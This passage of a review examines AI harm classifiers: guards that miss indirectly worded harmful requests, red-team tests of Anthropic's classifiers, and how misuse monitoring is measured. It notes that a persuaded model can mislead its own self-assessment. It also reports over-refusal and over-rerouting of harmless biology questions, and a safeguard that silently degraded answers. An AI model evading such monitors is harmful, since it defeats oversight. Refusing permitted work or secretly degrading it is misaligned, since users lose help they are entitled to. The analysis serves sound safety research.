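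The method also worked on Llama Guard 3. Varying only the harmful examples raised its recall from 5% to 99% but led it to flag 38% of indirect harmless messages. Varying both the harmful and harmless examples gave 91% recall and reduced those false flags to 1.3%. But false flags on XSTest rose to 30%, and the two additions brought them down only to 13%. All of Karne's requests are single messages in English, and the same method of rewriting produced the training and test versions. The smaller gains on the 24 other sets probably better indicate how a retrained guard would do on unfamiliar text.

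### Can people recognise the intent?

Training can help a guard detect the purpose behind indirect text only if the text contains evidence of that purpose. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether human readers could see the purpose that guards missed. They attached a reason to ordinary instructions for a kitchen robot, such as turning on a stove. They kept the task the same and varied the reason, which was either harmless or harmful at one of three levels of explicitness.

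Two annotators who did not know each instruction's level saw harmful intent in 82% of the indirect instructions, 100% of the blunt ones and 10% of the harmless ones. At thresholds that Karne and Balaji had set on ordinary chat messages, Llama Guard 3 flagged 6% of the indirect instructions and WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged none, although all three flagged more than 90% of the blunt ones. The robot model that could handle the added sentence carried out harmful and harmless instructions equally often, so it added no protection.

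Karne and Balaji conclude that most of the gap reflects failures by the guards, not ambiguous instructions. Part of it, though, comes from the thresholds. The annotators flagged 10% of the harmless instructions as harmful, while the guards flagged 1%. When Karne and Balaji reset the thresholds to flag about 10% of a separate set of 71 harmless robot instructions, WildGuard caught more than 80% of the indirect harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5 of the 51 harmless controls. It then did about as well as the annotators. Llama Guard 3 still missed most of the indirect runs. WildGuard's scores evidently contained much of the information needed to detect these runs, but its chat threshold discarded it. Llama Guard 3 seems to have lacked that information.

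### Training a guard to state the intent

Most guards classify a text directly. *Paved with True Intents* tests whether they improve if they first describe what the writer wants. It uses the AIMS dataset, which has 1,724 human annotations of 1,275 prompts, each with a one-sentence description of intent and a harm rating.

To find difficult prompts, the researchers trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix's English prompts, ran them on the rest, and kept prompts with an average harm score between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then annotated a selection of these without seeing the original labels. The students agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.55), and their ratings matched the WildGuardMix labels for about 72% of the prompts. Another 15% of the prompts changed from safe to harmful, and 12% changed from harmful to safe. These rates come from borderline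 prompts, so they are weak evidence about errors in WildGuardMix as a whole.

The researchers used the annotations in four kinds of training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to write the annotator's description followed by the label.
- In preference training, it also sees descriptions to avoid. These are its own alternative readings of a prompt, either ones that lead to the wrong label or ones that reach the right label but misdescribe the writer's goal.
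- In distillation, a larger model receives the correct label and the annotator's description and writes an explanation. A smaller model learns to produce the explanation, the description and the label.
- In reinforcement learning, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt and receives a reward for each one. Training makes the better attempts more likely.

The reward in the last method is a product of four numbers:

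reward = format × correct label × length of description × match with the annotator's description

A wrong label makes the reward zero. If the label, format and length are right, a description that matches the annotator's gets 1, a partly matching one gets 0.5, and a poor one gets 0.1. Another language model judges the match. In a sample of cases, it agreed with a human expert on whether to reject a description 74% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

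The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The averages cover five public benchmarks, including the two shown.

| Model | XSTest | ToxicChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 90.4 | 51.6 | 74.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.8 | 66.4 | 79.2 |
| Preference training, wrong-label readings | 88.4 | 73.3 | 81.2 |
| Distillation (into Gemma 3 12B) | 93.6 | 70.2 | 82.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, label reward only | 90.4 | 68.5 | 81.8 |
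| Reinforcement learning, label and intent rewards | 95.8 | 74.3 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard, for comparison | 94.5 | 65.2 | 80.4 |

The best model has a higher average than any of the dedicated guards in the comparison, despite training on so few prompts. But not every method shows a benefit from intent. The preference-training score of 81.2 comes from a single run, which the researchers picked from ten for its results on separate validation data. The ten runs averaged 79.5, hardly better than supervised fine-tuning. Runs that rejected misdescribed goals averaged 78.6, which is slightly worse.

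The reinforcement learning comparison gives stronger evidence. Both versions had to describe the intent, but only one was rewarded for describing it as the annotator had, and that reward added 1.8 points. A separate distillation test used the same prompts and training method and changed only the annotations. The average was 80.0 with the original labels, 81.1 with the new labels, and 82.2 with the new labels and descriptions. About half of that small gain therefore came from the new labels alone.

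A model can describe a prompt's intent correctly and still mislabel the prompt. The reinforcement-learning model passed 71 harmless ToxicChat prompts that the supervised model had wrongly flagged. In six of those cases, the two models described the intent in much the same words but gave opposite labels. The supervised model's error in those six came from something else in the prompt, probably a harm word.

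### Pairing harmful and harmless requests

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training texts, changed in a chosen respect, to the training set. In one form, which includes Karne's three wordings, the wording changes but the label stays the same. In the other, a small change reverses the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard from the company Astroware AI, traces the second form to Kaushik and colleagues, who in 2020 edited documents just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on the original documents did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa.

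HaloGuard applies the idea to harmful prompts. It divides its policy into 2,940 narrow subjects and uses language models to write the training texts. Each harmful subject has a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible but has a legitimate purpose. For example, a request for help poisoning someone might be paired with a question about how hospitals detect poisoning. Words like "poison" then appear under both labels, so they are less useful for predicting harm. The dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are everyday requests.

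The developers describe the pairs as differing only in intent, but the harmless request in each pair also asks for different information. The pairs can therefore teach a guard to distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic, but not to distinguish between people who send the same request with different intentions.

Karne's rule suggests that the guard could also learn to treat a legal, historical or clinical angle as a sign that a prompt is safe, if that angle appeared only under the "safe" label. Many of the harmless counterparts take such an angle, so the developers try to prevent this by using the same framings and formats for both harmful and harmless prompts.

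For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard then treated non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers corrected this by translating the harmless counterparts too, for 46 languages in all. Karne found the same kind of error with indirect wording in a different guard, so both projects support the rule that harmful and harmless prompts should be balanced in style.

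The developers report these averages for seven benchmarks:

| HaloGuard version | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 90.9 | 4.3% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.0 | 3.5% |

The developers say that in their own tests the smaller version beats every other open guard they tried, including one with 27 billion parameters. Some of the benchmarks may favour their guard. They modelled the style of their synthetic prompts on the published training sets of WildGuard's data, Aegis, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat, then tested the guard on the test sets from the same sources. They kept the test prompts out of training, but the guard had still seen similar writing. Two more of the seven benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts.

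The developers also judge that most of the harmful prompts their guard seems to miss are harmless prompts with wrong labels. That may be true, given how many labels the AIMS annotators changed, but the developers benefit from this conclusion, and independent reviewers would be better placed to check it. The average scores do not separate the effect of the pairs from the effects of the dataset's size, the translations or the underlying model.

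### Intent inferred from text alone

None of these projects had data on what real senders wanted. The AIMS annotators were told to infer intent only from the prompt. Their description of the intent behind the bare question about rat poison would fit the parent and the poisoner equally well. HaloGuard's developers had a language model write the harmful and harmless purposes in its data. The benchmark labels have the same limitation.

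Many guards still miss much of the harmful intent that a text can reveal. Annotators saw harmful intent in most of the indirect robot instructions, and retraining helped Qwen3Guard catch indirect requests that it had missed. A written description of the intent also helps a reviewer tell whether the guard identified the intent incorrectly or identified it correctly but gave the wrong verdict.

A chatbot deciding whether to answer may only need to know what the text asks for, since the answer will contain the same information whoever receives it. This reasoning defends account bans much less well, because a ban is a judgement about a person.

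## Whether flagged text predicts harm

An operator who bans an account treats the person's messages as evidence of what that person may do next. Checking whether the messages predict harm requires records of later events, and researchers can link very few of these to harm scores.

### What an outcome test needs

A text can lead to harm because its author acts, because a reader acts on it, or because a chatbot answers it with dangerous information. Researchers have to track what authors do later to test whether flagged text justifies bans or reports to the police. To test whether posts incite mobs, they have to track what readers do, because the author may not take part in the violence.

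A study of authors would have four steps:

1. Fix the classifier and the threshold, and record every score before anyone knows the outcomes. People who read old messages after an attack find warning signs easily.
2. Choose an outcome and a period in advance, such as a conviction for serious violence within a year.
3. Look for that outcome among unflagged people as well as flagged ones.
4. Compare the rate among flagged people with the base rate among all users.

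The table gives invented results for a service with a million users.

| Group | People | Later commit serious violence | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Not flagged | 999,000 | 18 | 0.0018% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.002% |

Flagged people in this example are 100 times as likely as the average user to become violent, so the flag helps predict violence. But 998 of the 1,000 flagged people do not become violent, and the classifier misses 18 of the 20 people who do. An analyst needs every row to see this, and could not judge the classifier knowing only that two flagged people had become violent.

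### Why such data are rare

Serious violence is so uncommon that even a study of a million people would leave wide uncertainty about how often flagged people commit it. If the study flagged 1,000 people and two of them committed serious violence, the true rate among flagged people could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%.

Privacy is another obstacle. A service may know a user only by an email address, and researchers would have to match that address to a real person and then to police or court records. They would have to do this for the unflagged users too, nearly all of whom have done nothing to justify the search. The records are also incomplete, because victims do not report every crime and governments do not count every kind of crime.

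A flag can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose six of the 1,000 flagged people were planning attacks, and the operator's reports to the police stopped four of them. The study would find two violent people and count the other four as false alarms, so a useful classifier would look worse than it was. If the operator bans someone instead, that person may move to another service, where the operator can't see what they write.

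An operator could avoid this by recording scores for a while without acting on them, but nobody could responsibly ignore what looks like a plan for murder. A milder option is to compare accounts just above the ban threshold with accounts just below it. Their scores are nearly the same but only the first group is banned, so a difference in later violence would be evidence of the ban's effect. Because such violence is rare, the comparison would need an enormous number of accounts.

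### HarmPot

Some researchers have instead asked annotators to judge the risk of violence directly. In *HarmPot*, Kumar, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) define harm potential as a public post's potential to cause physical violence offline, whether or not the post is hateful. They developed their scheme for India, where rumours on social media about supposed child kidnappers led to mob killings in 2018.

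Annotators rate physical and sexual violence separately, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Rating | Meaning | Typical posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No link to violence | Unrelated remarks, captions to news links, criticism of public figures |
| 1 | Likely to lead to violence only in a few specific contexts | Slurs and negative stereotypes about a community |
| 2 | Likely to trigger violence in most contexts | Accusations against a community, or justifications of violence against it |
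| 3 | High potential for violence in any context | Explicit calls for violence or attempts to instigate it |

The scale therefore records how many situations a post would be dangerous in, not how likely violence is. A call to murder that nobody reads gets a 3. A false report that two strangers have taken a child may contain no slur or call for violence, so it fits none of the typical cases well, but such rumours have led to killings.

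Besides the rating, annotators record who the post mentions, by caste, religion, descent, gender and political ideology. They also record whether it appeared at a time when the same words may be more dangerous, such as during a riot, an election, a religious festival or the pandemic, or after an extremist attack. They mark grammatical features such as commands, warnings and wishes, which the researchers take as signs of the speaker's intention. They classify the post's role as attack, defence, instigation, support for violence that has already begun, or counter-speech.

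These details help distinguish between posts that share an alarming word. For example, "I felt like a bulldozer trying to catch a butterfly" gets a 0, while a post welcoming fear of bulldozers as a way to keep order gets a 1.

The researchers used records of real violence to find relevant posts. The Indian government had stopped collecting hate crime data in 2017, so they used a non-governmental organisation's list of more than 1,100 incidents. They chose a little over 150 with a link to social media and gathered about 574,000 posts in Hindi and English from before and after the incidents. Three annotators then rated each of about 2,000 posts, from more than 100 incidents.

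In a first trial on around 500 posts, the annotators' ratings had a kappa of only 0.25. The researchers merged overlapping categories, added others and clarified the guidelines, which raised kappa to 0.53. They found most of the remaining disagreements reasonable and published each annotator's ratings instead of requiring a single answer.

Kumar and colleagues also applied the scale to posts from older collections of abusive language. In HASOC, a series of datasets on hateful and offensive posts, most posts labelled profane got a 0 or a 1. This is an improvement on datasets that treat rudeness as harm. But most posts labelled as hate got a 3, which is surprising because the guidelines give slurs and stereotypes a 1. Either the HASOC posts were unusually violent or annotators gave posts higher ratings for being hateful.

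HarmPot is more closely tied to actual violence than most harm-correlation datasets, because its posts are connected to known incidents. But the researchers chose those incidents because violence had occurred. To learn how often such posts precede violence, they would also need posts from similar towns, festivals and elections where there was no violence. The ratings are still proxy labels, because nobody established which posts had caused violence.

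### The shared task

TRAC-2024 was a shared task, in which several teams build classifiers for the same data and compare their scores. Teams predicted the 0-to-3 rating of posts in Indian languages and the identities likely to be targeted. In *NJUST-KMG at TRAC-2024 Tasks 1 and 2*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2024) report F1 scores of 0.73 for the rating and 0.96 for the identities, which put them second in both.

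The team concentrated on the rating. Its single models reached at most 0.70, and a larger version of one did no better than the smaller one. Early models often confused the top three levels of harm. To separate these levels, the team used contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent examples of the same class similarly and examples of different classes differently. This raised the F1 of two models by about one point each, and combining several models raised the score to 0.73.

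The 0.73 score measures agreement with the annotators, including any mistakes they made, not success at forecasting riots and lynchings. The 0.96 score is for recognising which group a post is about, and posts often name a religion or a party outright. Recognising the group does little to predict whether anyone will attack it.

### Hateful posts and crime by area

Other researchers have used recorded crimes as the outcome, usually comparing places or weeks instead of people. In *Hate in the Machine* (2020), Williams, Burnap and colleagues compared tweets in London with police records over eight months in 2013 and 2014. A classifier flagged 294,361 tweets as hateful towards Black people or Muslims, and the police had recorded 6,572 racially or religiously aggravated crimes. The researchers divided the city into 4,720 small areas and, after controlling for census measures, found that areas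 and months with more hateful tweets tended to have more of these crimes.

There were about 45 hateful tweets for every recorded crime. Even if a different hateful tweet had led to each crime, at least 97% of the tweets would have led to none.

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, went further towards showing cause and effect. They measured anti-refugee feeling across Germany by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. When such posts increased, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use than in otherwise similar towns. This link weakened or vanished during internet and Facebook outages, which would be hard to explain if the posts merely reflected existing hostility.

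Whether social media leads to hate crime seems to depend on the place. In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues found that wider use of social media led to more ethnic hate crimes in Russian cities, but only where nationalist feeling was already strong. This supports HarmPot's attention to context and is a problem for any classifier whose only input is the text.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz later studied a German law that fines platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. They estimate that the law reduced hate crimes against refugees by 1% for each standard deviation of far-right Facebook use in a town. Removing posts may therefore prevent some violence, although the estimate does not show which posts mattered.

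None of these studies can identify a dangerous author. Suppose one district has 200 hateful posts and 10 hate crimes, while another of the same size has 100 posts and 5 crimes. The totals would be the same whether the people who wrote the posts committed all of the crimes or none of them. A local dispute could have caused both the posts and the crimes, or the crimes could have prompted the posts. Inferring something about individuals from a pattern between groups is called the ecological fallacy.

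A classifier can also be good enough for such a study but useless for judging individuals. Random labelling errors largely even out across thousands of areas, but errors that follow dialect do not. A classifier that wrongly flags a minority's speech would count more "hate" where more members of that minority live, and those areas may also have more racist crime because more potential victims live there. Controlling for population make-up reduces this problem but may not remove it.

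### Lessons from suicide prediction

Health services can link a patient's records to later hospital visits and deaths, which gives medical researchers outcome data that researchers on harm classifiers mostly lack. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of 64 statistical models, with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models looked accurate overall, but most had a precision of 1% or lower for deaths by suicide, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 people they flagged did not die by suicide during the study.

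Models have since become more complex, but a 2025 review of machine learning by Spittal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. It covered 53 studies and more than 35 million medical records. About 6% of the people classed as high risk later died by suicide. More than half of those who later died by suicide or returned to hospital after self-harm had been classed as low risk. Precision above 1% does not necessarily mean these models are better, because precision also depends on the base rate of suicide among the people studied.

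Suicide is an imperfect comparison for violence because the two have different causes, and a plan typed into a chatbot may be stronger evidence than a diagnosis in a medical file. Still, these researchers could check their predictions against deaths, and they found very low precision despite good overall accuracy. A harm classifier that has been compared only with labels has not been checked against actual harm. A false alarm may also do more damage when it sends the police to someone's home than when it leads a doctor to offer extra care.

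### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, as DW reports. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not report it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that the company contacted police after the attack, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

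OpenAI banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", but required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others before reporting it to the police, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company explained that unannounced police visits can be distressing and that reports raise privacy concerns. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police about* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town.

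The case shows that an automated flag can pick out someone months before they kill. It shows almost nothing about accuracy, because the account became known through the attack. If one system flagged 1,000 accounts and another flagged 100,000, both including this one, the second might produce a hundred times as many false alarms, but the news reports after the attack would be identical. The case also doesn't show how many attackers had accounts that were never flagged.

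It also does not establish that a report would have prevented the attack. The police already knew of the shooter's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, though the guns were later returned, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny of other online*. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called the decision not to report "a missed opportunity". Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police. Khoo's worry is mainly about people who would never have become violent, so the two could agree on all the facts of this case and still disagree.

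The ban made the shooter harder to follow. O'Leary writes that OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after her name became public, despite having a system to detect people who return after a ban. Inactivity on the first account therefore did not mean that the danger had passed.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how clear the warning was. OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning in the account. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026, alleging that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack and asking that the conversations be released, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

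OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for reporting users to the police, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary says that the company would report the same account today. Writing criteria that catch a known case is easy, but their downside depends on how many other accounts meet them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people also discuss violence in fiction, history, politics and their own lives.

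OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The reports could have concerned 200 serious plots or 200 distressed and harmless people.

OpenAI has also decided to withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers "even when there's no sign of violent intent", according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. OpenAI can apply this rule without predicting which teenagers are dangerous, but it also withholds the information from harmless ones. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months. Outsiders could start to assess its flags if those reports included how many accounts it flagged, reviewed and reported, what the police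 found in each case, and how many people later charged with serious violence had accounts it never flagged.

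## Classifiers in use

There is little public information about how classifiers perform on real traffic, though OpenAI's planned safety reports would add to it. Some operators publish their own rates, which outsiders cannot check. Researchers audit commercial services by sending them labelled test texts, which may not resemble what users write. Users also describe what happened when a system blocked or banned them. A single report of this kind can show which part of the system failed, but not how often it fails.

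### Refusals on Claude's traffic

Anthropic screens conversations with its chatbot Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 version of its system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, has two stages. A linear probe on Claude's activations scores every exchange while Claude is still writing its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two results as log-odds:

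final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Suppose the probe returns log-odds of 2 (a probability of 0.88) and the classifier returns −4 (a probability of 0.02). The combined score is −0.7 (a probability of 0.33). With a threshold of 0.5, the probe alone would block this exchange, but the full system allows it.

Anthropic's researchers also train the probe to react less to single alarming words by averaging its log-odds over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.25, a probability of 0.22. Without averaging, the one token would have given a probability above 0.99. A passage with many technical terms can still score high, and the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

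From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where classifiers score messages without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would mean about 500 refusals per million queries.

The paper defines the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, so the figure includes any correct refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the same figure the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The refusal rate on harmless queries cannot be much above 0.05%, since harmful queries are rare, but it could be far lower, and someone would have to read the flagged queries to find out. If 450 of the 500 flagged queries were harmful, precision would be 90% and the refusal rate on harmless queries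 about 0.005%. If only five were harmful, precision would be 1% and that rate would be almost 0.05%.

Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87% from the first version of the system, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. According to NeuronFeed, that increase was measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals. The 2026 paper reports a much lower rate for its own version of the earlier system, probably because the researchers rebuilt it and chose new thresholds.

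| System | Share of production queries refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, rebuilt | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier (final system) | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

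The final system refused about a third fewer queries than the rebuilt system, not 87% fewer. Two of the intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one did. The final system's clearest advantage is its lower cost.

The third column comes from tests by people Anthropic paid to attack the system. A weakness counted as serious if one method of attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the rate for two classifiers in sequence, they would have expected to find one or two, so the last row is weak evidence of better protection. These tests measure how hard the system is to defeat, not its recall on real misuse. That recall is unknown because nobody knows how many dangerous queries passed unflagged in December 2025.

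An average over all traffic can also hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose 1% of queries are harmless questions about biology or chemistry, and all the refusals fall on them. The overall rate would still be 0.05%, but 5% of those questions would be refused.

Other companies use similar systems. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, describes OpenAI's protection against biological misuse of GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, then a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the response. Since the first stage sorts by topic, the share of traffic it flags mostly measures how often people discuss biology. Only the second stage's refusal rate would be comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

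### Rerouting on Claude Fable 5

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic used classifiers that cover a much wider range of requests but trigger a milder response. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.

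The 5% is not comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because the 5% is a share of sessions and the 0.05% is a share of queries. If each query independently had a 0.25% chance of being rerouted, a session of 20 queries would have a 4.9% chance of at least one reroute. The classifiers also covered more subjects.

The 5% is not an error rate either. Anthropic said it had set up Fable 5 to hand over "most requests related to biology and chemistry" because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of questions about bioweapons was enough. A classifier that reroutes a pupil's question about cells is following that policy. Its score may accurately estimate whether the question concerns biology, while the policy and the threshold determine that nearly everything on the topic is rerouted.

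In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced biology-related reroutes by about 85% in the company's testing. The company expected users to notice the difference most on everyday health and educational questions, such as those about lab results or symptoms. If the new version lets no more harmful requests through, at least about 85 of every 100 earlier reroutes were unnecessary.

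With rerouting, the parent asking about rat poison would have received an answer from a slightly weaker model, which is far better than no answer. Rerouting is a bigger problem for people who need the stronger model for their work. Anthropic still uses it with a later model, Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, exchanges flagged as cybersecurity risks still go to Opus 4.8, but less often than with Fable 5.

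One of Fable 5's safeguards reduced the model's usefulness for developing advanced language models without notifying the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a forum post, describes widespread anger when people learned of it. Part of the objection was to withholding the ability at all. The secrecy is a fault in how the operator acts on the classifier's scores, and it would remain one even if every score were accurate. A researcher who receives a poor answer cannot tell whether the model failed or a classifier intervened, so nobody reports the false alarms and the operator loses a way to find them.

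### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic system, in use since June. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

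On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model that follows written instructions, so the 78% measures agreement between two automated systems. It approximates recall only to the extent that the stronger classifier is correct.

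Self-assessment's rate of agreement with the stronger classifier could differ greatly from its true recall. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, but only 600 of them are harmful, so it misses 400 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the stronger classifier flagged. Those 780 could include all 600 harmful conversations or as few as 380. Self-assessment might also flag all 400 that the stronger classifier missed, or none. Its true recall could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 100%, even though the agreement rate is 78%.

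If the 1% is also measured against the stronger classifier, some of the positives counted as false may be correct. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But a user who persuades Claude that a harmful request is innocent may also mislead its self-assessment, since the same model responds to the request and assesses it.

The published rates do not determine precision, which also depends on how often the stronger classifier flags conversations. If it flags 1 conversation in 1,000, it would also flag about 7% of the conversations that self-assessment flags. If it flags 1 in 100, it would also flag about 44% of them. Both percentages would still measure only agreement between self-assessment and the stronger classifier.

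Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November 2026 Anthropic advised other developers to check automated graders against human experts and to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it helps with harmful ones. Having experts read a sample of self-assessment flags, without knowing which system raised each one, would apply this advice directly.

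Business Today reports that, for now, a self-assessment flag marks a conversation for later investigation and does not block anything, while other safeguards act in real time. The user has usually read the reply before the investigation. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations under its existing policies, according to the same report. A 1% false positive rate would be very high for bans but may be tolerable for choosing what to examine next, although people whose conversations are examined lose some privacy.

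### What people found when they read the flags

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the review that followed this mistake by Anthropic. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in everything people had written during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read flagged conversations.

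| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate attempts to provoke the model, as a test | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful uses.

A tester paid to ask for a dangerous recipe writes much the same words as someone who wants to use it. Knowing the writer's job is usually enough to tell them apart, but not always. Anthropic says someone with harmful aims could probably have got a job with one of its contractors before April 2026.

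The review covers only transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, so it doesn't measure how much harmful content Sonnet 5 missed. The transcripts also come from contractors, whose conversations contain far more deliberate tests than those of ordinary users.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services, including social media platforms, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. For automated systems, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The article does not give a formula for these indicators, and the choice of formula can greatly change the result.

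Suppose a platform's classifier removes 100,000 posts in a year. Users appeal 2,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 1,000 of those posts. Staff also recheck a random sample of 1,000 removed posts and judge that 80 should have stayed up. The platform handles 100 million harmless posts in total.

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restored posts as a share of appeals | 1,000 ÷ 2,000 | 50% |
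| Wrong removals in the random sample | 80 ÷ 1,000 | 8% |
| Restored posts as a share of all removals | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 | 1% |
| Wrong removals as a share of all harmless posts | 8,000 ÷ 100 million | 0.008% |

All four figures describe the same system in the same year. The 1% figure counts every removal without an appeal as correct, although people may not have appealed because they did not notice the removal, did not understand the process, or expected to lose. A platform could lower this figure by making appeals harder. The 50% figure has the opposite bias, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong.

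The random sample is the best guide to precision if the staff who recheck the posts do not defer to the classifier. The last figure is the false positive rate, and it is the only one of the four that could reasonably be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%. None of the four measures missed harm, which requires a sample of posts that the classifier did not flag.

### Audits by outside researchers

Researchers ran many early audits on Perspective API because they could send it any sentence and get a score. They found that it gave high scores to harmless mentions of gay people and to ordinary African American English, and that it often flagged posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

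Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, is closing the service. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. After that date, researchers will be unable to repeat the old tests, and platforms will need new thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from another classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from Perspective.

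Classifiers other than Perspective have these problems too. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five widely used commercial moderation services with five million queries from four datasets. It found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five missed hate speech in coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. The services also wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

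When a classifier scores a harmless post higher than a harmful one, the fault is in the scores, and no threshold can classify both posts correctly. Suppose a service gives 0.8 to a post condemning an insult and 0.3 to a coded attack. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the post condemning the insult. Raising the threshold enough to spare that post misses the coded attack and any other attacks that score below the new threshold.

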